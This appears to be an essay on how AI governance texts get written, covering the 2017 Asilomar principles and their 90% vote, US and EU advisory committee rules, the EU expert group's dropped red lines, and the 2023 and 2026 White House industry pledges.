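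As Austin describes it, the accord looks more like what Elster called bargaining, which works through threats and promises, than like ordinary capture. Before the lunch, Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who had been at the signing, revealed that the agency was investigating several of the signatories. The companies wanted permission to coordinate on safety, and the administration wanted speed. Bargaining may be no better for the public than capture, since the two sides could settle on terms that suit only themselves, and inviting fewer executives wouldn't prevent that.

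Greene and colleagues provide some evidence for a rough comparison. They analysed seven public statements on AI ethics issued between 2015 and 2018, including those of OpenAI, Axon and the Partnership on AI, a body founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large companies. The Asilomar principles were not among the seven. The lead author coded the texts for recurring themes, and the other two reviewed the results. They found that the statements never scrutinised business decisions as closely as how engineers design systems, and that none offered "not building" as a real alternative. They suggested that AI companies' involvement might partly explain the absence of limits.

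But one of the seven was the Toronto Declaration, which representatives of Amnesty International, Access Now and other human rights nonprofits drafted with an academic specialist. It went only slightly further than the rest, stating that companies "should consider not deploying" a system when the risk to rights is too high. If human rights groups wrote much the same thing without a company majority, company seats can't be the whole explanation. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to how these bodies chose whom to convene, and they present the exclusion of more critical researchers as fair speculation.

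Researchers who work for companies do not always side with the industry. Luke Stark, for example, was at Microsoft Research when he helped write this critique of corporate ethics statements.

### Framing

The Toronto case fits the framing objection better. That objection holds that the harm comes less from any particular clause than from the assumptions all the clauses share. Greene and colleagues argue that the seven statements treat AI as inevitable and its problems as mainly technical, which experts should solve by building better systems. The Partnership on AI described "Engagement of Experts" separately from "Engagement of Other Stakeholders", which Greene and colleagues summarize as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them."

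They also note that the Montreal Declaration, written by academics and industry practitioners in that city, raises a question that its principle on justice leaves out. The section on justice asks about wealth and power concentrating in a small number of AI companies, but the principle that follows is about developing AI that promotes justice and reduces discrimination. A reader who sees only the principle wouldn't know that anyone had asked about the companies.

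Agreed wording can hide a dispute as well as omit one. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that people disagree about what the public interest requires, and that even the values closely associated with it, such as fairness, have several meanings. Two guests can both sign a demand for fair AI when one means equal error rates and the other means that the police shouldn't have the system at all. The article concludes that it matters who decides, how they resolve disagreements and how they account for the result.

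The objection holds only if there was a real disagreement, the text conceals it, and later readers take the text as settling the matter. Greene and colleagues provide good evidence for the first two conditions but little for the third, because they studied documents rather than their readers. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the paper on the AI safety community, makes a wider argument, which the interviewer summarises in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*. She argues that familiar narratives about AI help determine which research governments fund and what policymakers imagine. That is plausible, but a narrative may have been familiar before any meeting endorsed it. The human rights groups in Toronto, for example, seem to have brought much of the frame with them.

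The best reply is that every text leaves something out, and a published one at least gives opponents something to quote. Officials who share an assumption without writing it down are much harder to criticise. This is a good defence of publishing principles, but it doesn't justify presenting a majority's view as everyone's. An organiser could avoid that by printing the dissents.

### What reformers would make public

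Most of these objections depend on facts that outsiders can't check. Outsiders can't test for capture without seeing the drafts, or judge whether the participants lacked some kind of knowledge without knowing who they were. Reformers who accept that privacy helps people speak candidly therefore propose letting organisers keep the conversation private if they publish the guest list, the agenda, the sources of funding and the successive drafts.

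If an organiser releases the names and programme a month beforehand, a group can ask for a missing subject to be added while there's still room. Funding matters because a shared funder can connect guests who otherwise look independent. Ahmed and colleagues describe how the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the organisations and projects that expanded the AI safety community in 2022.

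Drafts are the most useful record for critics and the riskiest for participants. Dated versions would show, for example, that a ban became a recommendation on the second afternoon. They needn't show who asked for the change, but readers will guess if only one company sells the product. The organisers could reduce this risk by withholding earlier drafts until the final text is ready.

Austin wants governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, but publication alone provides only transparency and does not give anyone a say. Some reformers would add a public comment period or a parallel public track at summits.

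### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

The United States has had a law of this kind since 1972. It is stricter than the reformers' bargain in one respect, because it opens the meetings themselves to the public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), covers nearly any committee, panel, task force or conference that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Such a committee can't meet until it has filed a charter stating its purpose, its estimated cost and whom it reports to. Its membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and there must be safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

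The government must announce each meeting, normally fifteen days in advance. Members of the public may attend and submit statements. The minutes must record who was present and what they concluded, and anyone may inspect the agenda, working papers and drafts, subject to the exceptions in freedom of information law. A federal official must attend and can adjourn the meeting. The President or the head of the agency can close a session, but only by giving written reasons from a statutory list, which includes classified information and trade secrets but not a general wish for candour.

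The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* quotes a description of the law as "not a public participation statute". The public may watch and comment but not vote. But within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the President must tell Congress what the administration will do about it or why it will do nothing.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply to the Senate forums. It covers only groups that a statute, the President or an agency established, or that the President or an agency uses, and its definition of an agency excludes Congress. Schumer and the other three senators could therefore choose their guests and close the meetings without filing anything.

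A White House meeting with executives can also fall outside the Act, even though the President is the host. The General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees, illustrates why in *When is Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Applicable?*. In its example, the head of an agency holds a series of meetings with senior executives to hear how each of their companies coped with shrinking budgets. The Act doesn't apply, because the official wants individual experiences and not the group's advice. It would apply if the official asked the same executives to deliberate and recommend something together. GSA warns that the question of whether the Act applies is more likely to arise if the same people attend every time.

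This distinction made sense for ordinary consultation, but it fits AI pledges badly. Executives who each promise something at a single meeting are arguably not giving advice, so the rules on balance and openness may not apply, even though the meeting ends in a signed text. Later meetings among the signatories may also be exempt, because the Code of Federal Regulations excludes groups that private organisations create unless the executive branch actually manages or controls them.

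Officials can also avoid the Act by forming a committee made up entirely of federal employees, which it doesn't cover. After the accord, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If all its members are federal officials, the public has no right under the Act to attend its meetings or see its minutes. The Act also exempts all Central Intelligence Agency committees, and the director of national intelligence can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds.

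The gap that matters most for who writes the text concerns subcommittees. GSA reasoned in *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001) that a subcommittee reporting to a parent committee doesn't itself advise the government, so none of the Act's requirements apply to it. A small group can therefore write a draft in private and hand it to a balanced committee to debate in public. The committee's members are then amending somebody else's text, as the biologists were at Asilomar.

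Enforcement is also uncertain. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies government procedure, reports in *Federal Advisory Committee Act* that the Act's broad definition of an advisory committee has led to repeated litigation, and that it is an open question whether the Act itself lets private parties sue. Most challengers have relied on a more general law about agency procedure, so a union that thinks a committee is unbalanced can't count on the Act alone to get a hearing.

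### The European Commission's expert groups

The European Commission's rules are closer to the reformers' bargain, because they keep the discussion private by default but make much of the paperwork public. The Commission, which drafts European Union laws, adopted them in May 2016, after the European Parliament had twice frozen part of the budget for expert groups, partly over the number of seats business held.

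Officials generally have to fill the non-government seats through a public call for applications and seek a balance of expertise and interests as far as possible. A public register lists the members. Experts who sit as independent individuals must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Organisations, and individuals who represent a shared interest, must join the EU's register of lobbyists. The Commission also publishes agendas, minutes and members' submissions, with exceptions for matters such as commercial secrets. A group can open its discussions to the public if a majority votes for it and the responsible department agrees.

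One provision directly affects framing by letting members who lose a vote on a group's opinion have a statement of their reasons attached to it. A minister who reads the opinion then learns that the experts disagreed, and about what.

The rules share a weakness with the American Act. They apply only to groups that meet more than once, so they don't cover a single summit or dinner. They did cover the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018. Anyone could look up its 52 members and count how many came from industry, but one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, still protested afterwards that industry had weakened the group's ethics guidelines.

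## How the 2017 Asilomar principles were chosen

As Metzinger's protest about the European guidelines suggests, a public membership list doesn't show how many of the people in the room agreed with the text. The Future of Life Institute's invitation-only conference at Asilomar in January 2017 produced 23 principles for AI, on subjects from research funding to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability). The institute did report the level of agreement, saying that at least 90% of participants supported each principle.

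That is a high bar, but whether readers can fairly take the list as the view of the AI field depends on who voted and what they were voting on.

### From earlier reports to a final list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) says the purpose of the conference was to "discern the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". The organisers first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of views on how to manage it. They then looked for overlaps, simplified the list and turned it into a set of principles.

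Their account doesn't name the reports. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, described the result in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017) as something like a "meta-analysis" of earlier proposals. He mentioned those from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineers' professional body. Pooling reports this way favours ideas that several of them share, so an idea that appeared in only one would have been easy to lose.

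Before the conference, the organisers surveyed attendees on a draft list of principles, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list significantly. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list, added several principles, improved some existing ones and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept the 23 principles that had at least 90% support.

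The discussion at the conference can't have taken long. The published programme has no plenary session on the principles. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) places the work in breakout sessions, and two attendees remembered it happening over lunch. One of them, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, was on the organising committee. He told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that people had liked the sound of most of the principles and modified some of the others.

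*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex, gives a livelier account of the same session. Some people rolled their eyes at the project, while others became very emotionally invested in it. Alexander heard that other tables "did everything short of come to blows". At Alexander's table, a Harvard philosophy professor explained the reasoning behind each suggestion, encouraged debate and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. The professor seems to have moderated well, but this also means that a table's feedback may have depended on who was running it.

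The organisers controlled most of the drafting. They chose which reports to read, decided how to use the survey answers and presumably turned the groups' feedback into the options on the final survey. Even so, the attendees had far more chance to change the text than the biologists at Asilomar in 1975, who first saw their statement at breakfast on the last day.

In their account of the vote, the organisers don't explain how they chose between two versions of a principle when both passed, how many attendees answered the final survey, or whether the answers were anonymous. The institute also doesn't seem to have published the first list, the competing versions, the level of support for each principle or the items that failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell which principles everyone supported and which barely passed.

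### Who had a vote

Accounts of the attendance differ. *Tech Leaders establish 23 Principles for ensuring Beneficial A.I* (IIIM, 2017), published by an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, gives 150 participants. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) gives "over 1000", which is almost certainly a slip for "over 100". The caption to the group photograph, as Conn published it, lists 157 people, including 16 who missed the picture, but omits two speakers, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. Nine of the people listed were local organisers, so 150 guests is about right.

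Nobody has published who chose these guests. The scientific organising committee had seven members, three of whom held posts at Google, Microsoft or IBM. The sponsors were Elon Musk, the investors Jaan Tallinn and Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project, and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines. All three individual sponsors attended the conference. Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, according to GeekWire. Tallinn had co-founded both the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Cambridge centre welcomed the principles and stated that its researchers and advisers had helped to develop and agree them (CSER, 2017).

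The guests held differing views. They included Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and the researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who both became prominent critics of the AI industry. Alexander noticed many distinguished AI researchers who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. Under the 90% rule, if 150 people voted, any 16 of them could block a principle, so the sceptics must at least have found the final wording tolerable.

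The guest list was narrow in other ways. Alexander described the attendees as mostly Americans and Europeans, who realised during the conference that they lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. The institute had just held a two-day workshop for its research grant recipients. Twenty-five of the recipients who spoke there appear in the conference photograph or the list of people missing from it, so roughly one participant in six had received money from the host. The second principle calls for investments in AI to come with funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use. People with grants for such research would be expected to support this principle. They may well be right, but their votes are weak evidence of what other researchers thought.

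There is also some doubt about whom the participants could have represented. The institute wanted to know what "the AI community" believed, but Lin told Conn that no such community existed, only programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no shared training or professional identity. Many of the guests belonged to none of these groups, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The wide mix of guests probably improved the discussion, but it makes the percentage harder to interpret, because a sample can only represent a defined population.

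### What a 90% vote can show

Suppose that 80% of a field supports a principle and an organiser polls 100 of its members, chosen at random. On average 80 of them will support it, with a standard deviation (the usual size of the chance variation) of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 people. A result of 90 is two and a half standard deviations above the average. The exact probability of getting 90 or more is 0.57%, or about one in 175. With 150 people, the probability of reaching the same 90% share, which is 135 people, is about one in 1,300.

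Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the Asilomar result, even though the organisers kept only the principles that passed. If they had put 50 principles of this kind to a random sample of 100 people in the field, they could have expected fewer than one to reach 90% support. Either the field's support was close to 90% or higher, or the people at Asilomar differed from the field.

If 80% of a field supports a principle, supporters only have to be 2.25 times as likely as everyone else to be in the room for the vote to reach 90%, because that raises the ratio of supporters to others from 4:1 to 9:1. This could happen without an organiser screening anyone. Researchers who think that worrying about AI is a waste of time may get fewer invitations to a conference on making AI beneficial, and may turn down more of the ones they get.

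| Support in the field | Chance that a random sample of 100 has at least 90 supporters | How much likelier supporters must be to attend for the average vote to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Less than 0.001% | 3.9 times |
| 80% | 0.57% | 2.25 times |
| 85% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 58% | No difference needed |

The calculation assumes fixed wording, but the organisers changed the wording as they went. If a principle has 75% support, a drafting group can replace the clause that people dislike and try again. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who attended, told Conn (2017) in *Joshua Greene Interview* that the difficulty was making the principles general enough for agreement without leaving them completely empty. Alexander thought that most of them were "generic platitudes". If that is right, a survey of the whole field might also have found 90% support, and the figure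 would be accurate but not very informative.

The approval threshold affects which proposals are published. A 90% rule lets a small minority block a proposal, while a 10% rule, like the one Rice University reported for the 2025 anniversary meeting, lets a minority publish one that most attendees dislike.

A 2016 survey with a defined sample offers a comparison. Katja Grace, who was at Asilomar the following January, and several colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports that 352 people replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Forty-eight per cent thought society should give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% thought it should give less. This suggests that agreement among researchers fell well short of 90% when the question was about doing more than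 at present. The result is consistent with the Asilomar vote, because somebody who thinks current spending is about right can still endorse a principle that calls for funding without specifying an amount.

A hand-picked sample can also be informative if the organisers publish its limits. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey that asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the companies should do, and 51 replied. Readers can't assume that the 51 represent the field either, but they at least know that 41 people didn't answer.

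### Superintelligence and capability caution

No drafts were published, so people outside the institute cannot trace how the wording of each principle changed. The final wording and the attendees' comments still give some idea of how people with very different views could support the same sentence.

The last principle on the list is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit humanity as a whole, not a single country or organisation. The wording leaves open whether anyone will build such a system, so a sceptic could accept it as harmless. It also omits the option of not building one. By September 2025, the same institute was collecting signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe.

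Joshua Greene gave Conn the best argument for this principle. He borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a fair rule is one you would choose without knowing what your own position will be. In 2017 nobody knew which company or country would first build very powerful AI, so people could still agree that it should belong to everyone, though they might feel differently once somebody had it. But some guests faced less uncertainty than others. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, were at the conference, and their companies now build the most capable models. Lin called the principle the most ambitious of the 23 and wondered whose ethics it would follow, since everyone will propose their own.

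Principle 19, "Capability Caution", caused an open dispute. It states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Selman found this completely reasonable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported it because he thought safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the literal statement but disliked its apparent implication that superhuman AI might arrive very soon and that people should worry about it. He thought this worry distracted from job losses and from terrorists using AI.

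Weld signed the principles, so a count of supporters would group him with Yampolskiy, although the two disagreed about how much attention superintelligence deserves. The 90% figure measures whether people would accept each principle, not how they would rank it against the other 22 or against subjects missing from the list.

### Hibbard's missing principle

The institute has not named any principle that failed the vote. Bill Hibbard, an outsider who had written on AI safety and ethics, soon proposed one he thought was missing. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he argued that the list's transparency provisions were much too narrow. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and principle 8 calls for explanations when an AI system is involved in a court's decision. Hibbard wanted developers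 to tell everyone what every advanced AI system was for and how it worked.

Part of Hibbard's argument was that the other principles were vague. Principle 15 calls for sharing the prosperity that AI creates, which he pointed out could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for those who own the systems. Principle 12 gives people access to and control over the data they generate, but Hibbard thought people couldn't control how companies used that data without knowing what the companies' systems did. Without transparency, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably.

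Hibbard also anticipated two objections to openness. The first was that it might help criminals build dangerous AI, but he thought they would need data more than algorithms and that governments could detect large systems by their use of processors and electricity. The second was that companies and countries might lose a competitive advantage, but he thought the stakes for humanity outweighed that. The first objection still has some merit, since publishing the details of a powerful model could help people misuse it. A narrower principle, about disclosing a system's purpose, would have avoided most of that problem.

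Transparency may be a case of the organisers keeping out a subject that was already under discussion. Hibbard had published an article on it in 2016 with the AI researchers David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, so the proposal was ready. The institute knew of Hibbard, having invited him to its Puerto Rico conference in 2015, but it invited none of the three to Asilomar. Hibbard wrote that they could have argued there for a strong transparency principle.

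The omission of a broad transparency principle has at least two possible explanations. The principle may never have reached the final survey, or it may have failed there. At least 16 of the speakers at the workshop and conference held posts at technology companies, enough to block any principle they all opposed, though nothing suggests that they voted together. Hibbard's absence may have mattered a good deal if the principle never reached the survey, but if it failed there, three more votes would probably not have changed the result. The list of failed items would show which explanation is right.

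### How the organisers answered their critics

The organisers don't seem to have replied to Hibbard directly, but they defended their approach. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the local organisers, told Gizmodo that they wanted to include a very diverse set of people while grounding the process in the knowledge of developers who understood what they were building. He said of the vague goal of "beneficial intelligence", "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." For him, the important thing was that developers would think about the effects of their tools as well as their power.

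This is a reasonable defence of the principles as a way to start a discussion, which is how the institute's newsletter presented them, but a weaker defence of them as a consensus. If people read a principle in many ways, 90% support for it may conceal the kind of disagreement that the framing objection is about. A vote on aligning AI with human values couldn't settle which values people meant, and Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar rarely discussed this, though they often talked about alignment.

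After publication, the Future of Life Institute opened the principles to public comment. Conn told Joshua Greene that they were a start and that, after criticism, the institute wanted a discussion of each one. It published interviews and articles and invited readers to comment under them. *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* required comments to be civil and on topic, and banned links to personal blogs. The institute welcomed disagreement, but the vote had already taken place, and people outside the conference had no means of changing the principles. Gizmodo noted that there was no provision for updating them.

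Academic critics have objected more to the meeting than to individual principles. Garbowski's *A Critical Analysis of the Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) points out that the signatories included transhumanists (people who hope to improve human beings through technology) and company representatives. Blue and Hogan argue that the process promoted longtermist beliefs, restricted public engagement and strengthened industry's control over AI governance.

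Some of their evidence is weak. They interpret the session descriptions as partly about ways to circumvent regulation, but the session on law was about how to update legal systems and treaties to be fairer and keep pace with AI. They also think the principles assume that AI will become superintelligent, but principle 19 states that there is no consensus about AI's limits.

Alexander, who enjoyed the conference, provides better support for their claim about agenda setting. He described it as a "wildly successful" effort to make AI safety a normal subject for researchers. The organisers offered several days on weapons, bias and unemployment, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so that guests could tell colleagues they had come for the other sessions. He thought this created common knowledge that everyone considered the research valuable, whether or not they really agreed.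 If so, the vote both measured agreement and showed each researcher that the others had agreed, which can make a view easier to hold in public.

### The 5,720 signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now has 5,720 signatures. Treating these as votes on the text, or adding them to the conference result, would be a mistake because signatories could only endorse the finished list as a whole, whereas attendees could suggest changes and were asked about each version of each principle.

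The signatures accumulated over several years. GeekWire counted more than 800 soon after publication, and Gizmodo later reported nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. *California ACR 96* (2023), a state legislative resolution that reproduces the principles, puts the total at 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, so researchers in the field make up less than a third of the signatories.

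Anyone could sign the principles, but nobody counted the people who read them and declined. Hibbard, for example, refused because he thought signing would mean accepting the omission of transparency. The 5,720 signatures therefore show that thousands of people, including well-known ones such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, were willing to support the principles publicly, but not what share of AI researchers agreed with them.

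Organisers can also avoid claiming how many people agreed. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the conference secretariat adopted the principles on the basis of those discussions. Readers therefore know who is responsible for the text, but not how many of the experts would have voted for it.

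## Pledges and guidelines written with companies at the table

In 2018 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who later protested about the European guidelines, helped draft a list of AI uses that Europe should rule out. By Metzinger's account, most of the list was removed before publication. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, reportedly drafted a page of safety promises. Within about a week the US president and leaders of six AI companies had signed it.

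Whoever drafts a text should have an advantage, as Berg's committee did at Asilomar in 1975, but Metzinger's experience suggests that this advantage is not always enough. To judge how much the drafter mattered, it helps to know who proposed the text, who could amend it, what they took out and who signed, but the public record seldom includes all of this.

### The European expert group and its red lines

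The European Commission asked its High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Nearly half of the group's 52 members came from companies and trade associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Airbus and Bosch. About a third were academics, and fewer than ten represented consumers, workers, disabled people or digital rights groups. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

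Metzinger wrote about the group's work in "Ethics washing made in Europe", an article for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, when the guidelines came out. He counted four ethicists in the group. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online clothes retailer Zalando, had spent months drafting "red lines" and discussing them with the other members. The red lines covered lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

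Ala-Pietilä then gently asked whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". After that, many industry members, and others who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on removing the words "red lines" too. According to Metzinger, three of the red lines were dropped and the rest were weakened to "critical concerns".

The Commission published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. The draft no longer contained the red lines, so readers had no way of knowing that they had existed. It did state that members disagreed about how serious the critical concerns were, and it invited views on those concerns. The final guidelines kept covert AI systems, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as examples of such concerns.

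Metzinger lost this argument and is the main source for it. Some details also complicate the charge that industry softened the draft, since one of the two drafters worked for a company and some of the objectors didn't. But the account of the edit is probably accurate, because Metzinger named the people involved and the words they removed, which made it easy to contradict, and the published draft uses the milder phrase. Metzinger's larger claim, that companies encourage debates about ethics to delay regulation, is about motives, and the story of the red lines can't establish it.

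The other members could reasonably defend the change. Voluntary guidelines can't ban anything, so a list of prohibitions arguably belongs in advice to legislators. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals with AI. At least one red line therefore reappeared in a document for people who could enforce it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry members would block every prohibition.

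The guidelines list the members' names, but nobody signed the text as a company signs a pledge. The names come with a note that the members support the overall framework, though not necessarily every statement in it. The Commission added that the text was not its official position. The Commission's rules let members who lose a vote attach their reasons, but a group that keeps revising the wording until people stop objecting may never vote. Metzinger wrote to a newspaper instead, and still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

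The drafters in this case had months to work and a clear assignment, but they did not get the result they wanted. They needed the consent of a large group in which nearly half the members came from business, and the chair was willing to ask for changes.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House. The administration could arrange this meeting without Congress, which President Biden had urged to pass stricter limits on technology companies. Political divisions left little chance of such legislation, according to *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023), an Agence France-Presse report published by Space War.

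The companies did not issue a joint pledge that day. The White House announced $140 million for AI research and a plan to assess AI models in cooperation with the companies. David Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley's business school, said not to expect "anything particularly meaningful", but called it a good start.

Eleven weeks later, on 21 July, Biden announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, the original four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Meta had not been at the May meeting, which officials had said was for companies then leading the field.

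The administration had therefore called the meeting and chosen the companies. Much less is known about who wrote each sentence, because neither side published the drafts. The final text offers some clues, since in several places it fits what the signatories were already doing or had just decided:

- The companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model three days before the announcement. It could make this promise and go on giving its models away.
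- They promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, but not text. OpenAI had just withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because it was too inaccurate.
- Promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. GPT-4 and Claude 2, the best models that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering, fell outside them.

The pledge's wording neatly avoids the signatories' difficulties, as one would expect if each of them could refuse to sign. But this doesn't show that a company asked for the wording. Officials also knew that text is hard to mark reliably, and they may have preferred a promise the companies could keep.

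Some of the promises described existing practice. More than 50 outside experts had tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and OpenAI had offered rewards for reporting security flaws since April. The promise to use AI against society's greatest challenges hardly constrained companies that already advertised their products that way. The promise to share information about risks with governments and competitors probably added more. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, judged the deal "more symbolic than substantive", though a reasonable first step.

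This criticism applies most strongly to the most careful company. If OpenAI already asks outsiders to test its models and a competitor doesn't, a written commitment to do so changes nothing at OpenAI but may change the competitor's practice. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, accepted the same commitments that September. The text was already finished, so the original seven and the administration had in effect written the terms for them too.

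### The guest list for the lunch of 29 September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was also relying on voluntary arrangements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August. The meeting led to a new voluntary framework, which the government did not publish (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). But when executives next gathered at the White House, for a lunch on 29 September, Trump posted the resulting text online that night.

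On the morning of the lunch, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* that 31 people had confirmed. They identified 29 guests by name or position, besides the two hosts, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who may account for the other two places. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*, names some executives whom the list identified only by company.

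| Sector | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | Leaders or founders of Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir (two guests), Palo Alto Networks, ServiceNow and Exiger |
| Government | 10 | Vice President JD Vance, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the director of national intelligence, the national cyber director, the head of NASA and four White House officials |
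| Investors | 3 | David Sacks of Craft Ventures, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter and Chamath Palihapitiya of Social Capital |
| Universities, unions, charities and other civil society | 0 | |

About two thirds of the identified guests came from business. Sacks is hard to classify because he had been the White House "AI czar", but counting him as an official would barely change the proportion. The guests on the list had said they would come, so actual attendance may have been different. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 24 chief executives were at the lunch, more than are on the list.

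The company guests had different interests. Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for heavier regulation and a slowdown in AI development. Altman was at a company conference in San Francisco, so Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came instead. Four of the sixteen company guests ran chipmakers, which could expect to sell fewer chips if AI developers slowed down. Nobody on the list came from an independent AI testing organisation, although the text the guests agreed depends heavily on outside evaluators. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balanced membership probably didn't apply to the lunch.

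### Who wrote the accord

The idea apparently came from a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson, and they talked about AI. Gold (2026) first reported the story for the news site Semafor in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Stan (2026) described what followed in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Zuckerberg discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang helped gather support among the guests.

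It is fairly well established that Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of the accord. Gold relied on one source, and two more confirmed the account. Politico then spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect. All the sources were anonymous, some may have spoken to both outlets, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Still, the two outlets reported the same story within hours of each other, and nobody seems to have offered a different one.

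It is less clear what other people changed. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. Afterwards, a smaller group of executives, White House aides and advisers settled the principles in the Roosevelt Room, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Wall Street Journal's reporting. Amodei was in that conversation, so he at least had a chance to argue about the wording. The other guests had less opportunity and may only have been able to accept or decline the text.

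The same reporting says that when Amodei raised concerns about safety over lunch, Zuckerberg answered that the best way to deal with them was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice. The exchange illustrates the advantage of being the drafter. Zuckerberg had a page that people could sign that afternoon, so the discussion could turn from Amodei's list of problems to whether they would sign it.

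Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, recounted that Huang and others also asked Amodei why Anthropic's public warnings about AI were so extreme, and that Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. The executives then went outside and stood around Trump as a united group.

No earlier draft has become public, so outsiders can't tell what anyone removed, but they can see that the accord doesn't mention slowing AI development. The subject was live at the time, and two of the leading developers had recently argued for slowing down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the state dinner, 55% of respondents said that slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*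 (2026).

The drafter was not solely to blame for this omission. Trump had already threatened companies that tried to slow down, and Johnson also opposed a pause. If Amodei had written a draft that included a slowdown, Trump would almost certainly have refused to sign it. Zuckerberg and Huang wanted light regulation, and so did the host. Their influence is hard to separate from Trump's because they agreed with him on the main question.

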